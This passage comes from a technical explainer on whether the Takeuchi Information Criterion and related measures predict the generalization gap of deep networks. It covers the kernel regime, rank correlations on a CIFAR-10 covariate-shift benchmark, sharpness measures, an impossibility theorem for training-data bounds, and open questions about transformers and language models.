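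The population matrix H might still be invertible if the input distribution is varied enough. But the expansion requires the sample Hessian to be close to H, and it is not close in directions where H has curvature and the sample Hessian has none. The derivation makes them close by letting n grow while d stays fixed, whereas in a very wide network d is large relative to n.

The normal distribution in the proof also approximates the output of a very wide network over random draws of its initial weights, whereas the trace correction requires the distribution of θ̂ over random training sets.

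If a network is in this regime, methods for linear models are a more natural choice. For squared error and an exact fit, the leave-one-out formula from the previous section needs only the n × n kernel and the labels minus the initial outputs. With 40,000 images and one output, the kernel takes up 13 gigabytes, compared with 193 terabytes for H.

The experiments do not show which networks were in the regime. Naganuma and colleagues use d/n as a stand-in but say that a large value is not sufficient, because the learning rate, initial weights and architecture also matter. A direct test would measure how much the kernel changes during training, or how far the network's outputs depart from the linear approximation. They leave this to future work. The linear three-layer network with skip connections had a correlation of 0.90 at a d/n of only 0.02, so a large d/n is not necessary for a high correlation.

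They also left out two common techniques, batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside a network using averages over each batch) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), to stay closer to the regime. Augmentation also breaks the assumption that examples are independent, much as copied records do.

### Estimates from training data, with and without a shift

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* comes closer to the intended use of an information criterion, because it computes every measure from training data alone. It tests 40 measures, including the diagonal version of the trace term, on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings. It compares each measure with the gap in accuracy rather than loss, for ordinary test images, images with corruptions such as noise, and sequences of slightly perturbed images.

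The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the diagonal trace and the gap. A value of 0.08 means that, if there are no ties, the trace ranks 54 per cent of model pairs correctly.

| Network | Ordinary test images | Corrupted images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| ResNetV2-32 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
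| Average | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

On ordinary test images, the only case the theory covers, the average correlation is close to zero and its sign depends on the architecture. Naganuma and colleagues reported rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 for their large networks on similar images. This difference is what one would expect if the high correlations came mostly from the held-out labels, but the studies also differ in other ways that may explain part of it.

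The results for individual settings support the same conclusion. On ordinary images, the trace had an average correlation of 0.32 with the gap when only the learning rate varied, and −0.23 when only the weight decay varied. The second correlation is probably negative because weight decay keeps a network from fitting its training labels exactly. The training gradients then stay larger, which raises the estimated trace, while the gap tends to shrink. The benchmark's formula also leaves the curvature of the penalty out of H, although NIC and RIC would include it.

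Some sharpness measures, which record how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, did better. The best had average correlations of 0.35 on ordinary and corrupted images and 0.50 on perturbed ones. AIC's parameter count could not rank the runs of ResNetV2-32 or the three-layer network, because every run of the same architecture has the same count.

The derivation of TIC assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training set, so the higher correlations for altered images do not mean that TIC corrects for a shift in the data. In the example of estimating a mean with variance 1, shifting the new data by one unit adds 0.5 nats to the test loss for every n, but H, C and the correction do not change because they depend only on the original distribution. A relation between the trace and the loss of accuracy under a shift is therefore an empirical finding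 that may not carry over to other shifts.

It may not even carry over to another way of measuring the effect. The table's gap for corrupted images is training accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted test images. If the gap is instead ordinary test accuracy minus corrupted test accuracy, the average correlation is only 0.05. The correlation is 0.34 for Network in Network and −0.35 for ResNetV2-32, and both signs are the opposite of those on ordinary images.

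The benchmark also tested how well the measures could choose a run with a small gap on altered images. On a scale where 0 is the best available run and 1 the worst, choosing at random scored 0.39. The three information criteria (AIC, TIC and WAIC) averaged 0.24, and choosing the run with the highest accuracy on ordinary validation images scored 0.18. The best measure of sharpness scored 0.13. These scores cover only runs with a very low training loss, a restriction the researchers had not fixed in advance.

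Naganuma and colleagues report that *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar and colleagues, 2024) proves that no bound on the gap computed only from training data can be uniformly tight for overparameterised models, meaning tight for all learning algorithms and all data distributions at once. Suppose a network has memorised a thousand labels. The labels could follow a rule that the network has learned, or they could come from coin tosses, and a formula computed only from the training set must give the same answer in both cases. The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not rule out an estimate that works for the data and networks people commonly use. An analyst has to justify such an estimate by assumptions about the data and the training method, or by tests against held-out data.

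None of these experiments included transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Memory is no longer the main obstacle, because Kronecker-factored methods approximate each layer's block by the product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million. Naganuma and colleagues note that other researchers have extended these methods to transformers.

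Naganuma and colleagues suggest that TIC may suit large language models because their d/n is large. However, the scaling study they cite recommends about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If each token counts as one example, d/n is about 0.05, which is closer to the value for their TinyMNIST networks than to the value for VGG-16. Neighbouring tokens are also far from independent, so it is unclear what n should be in the correction.
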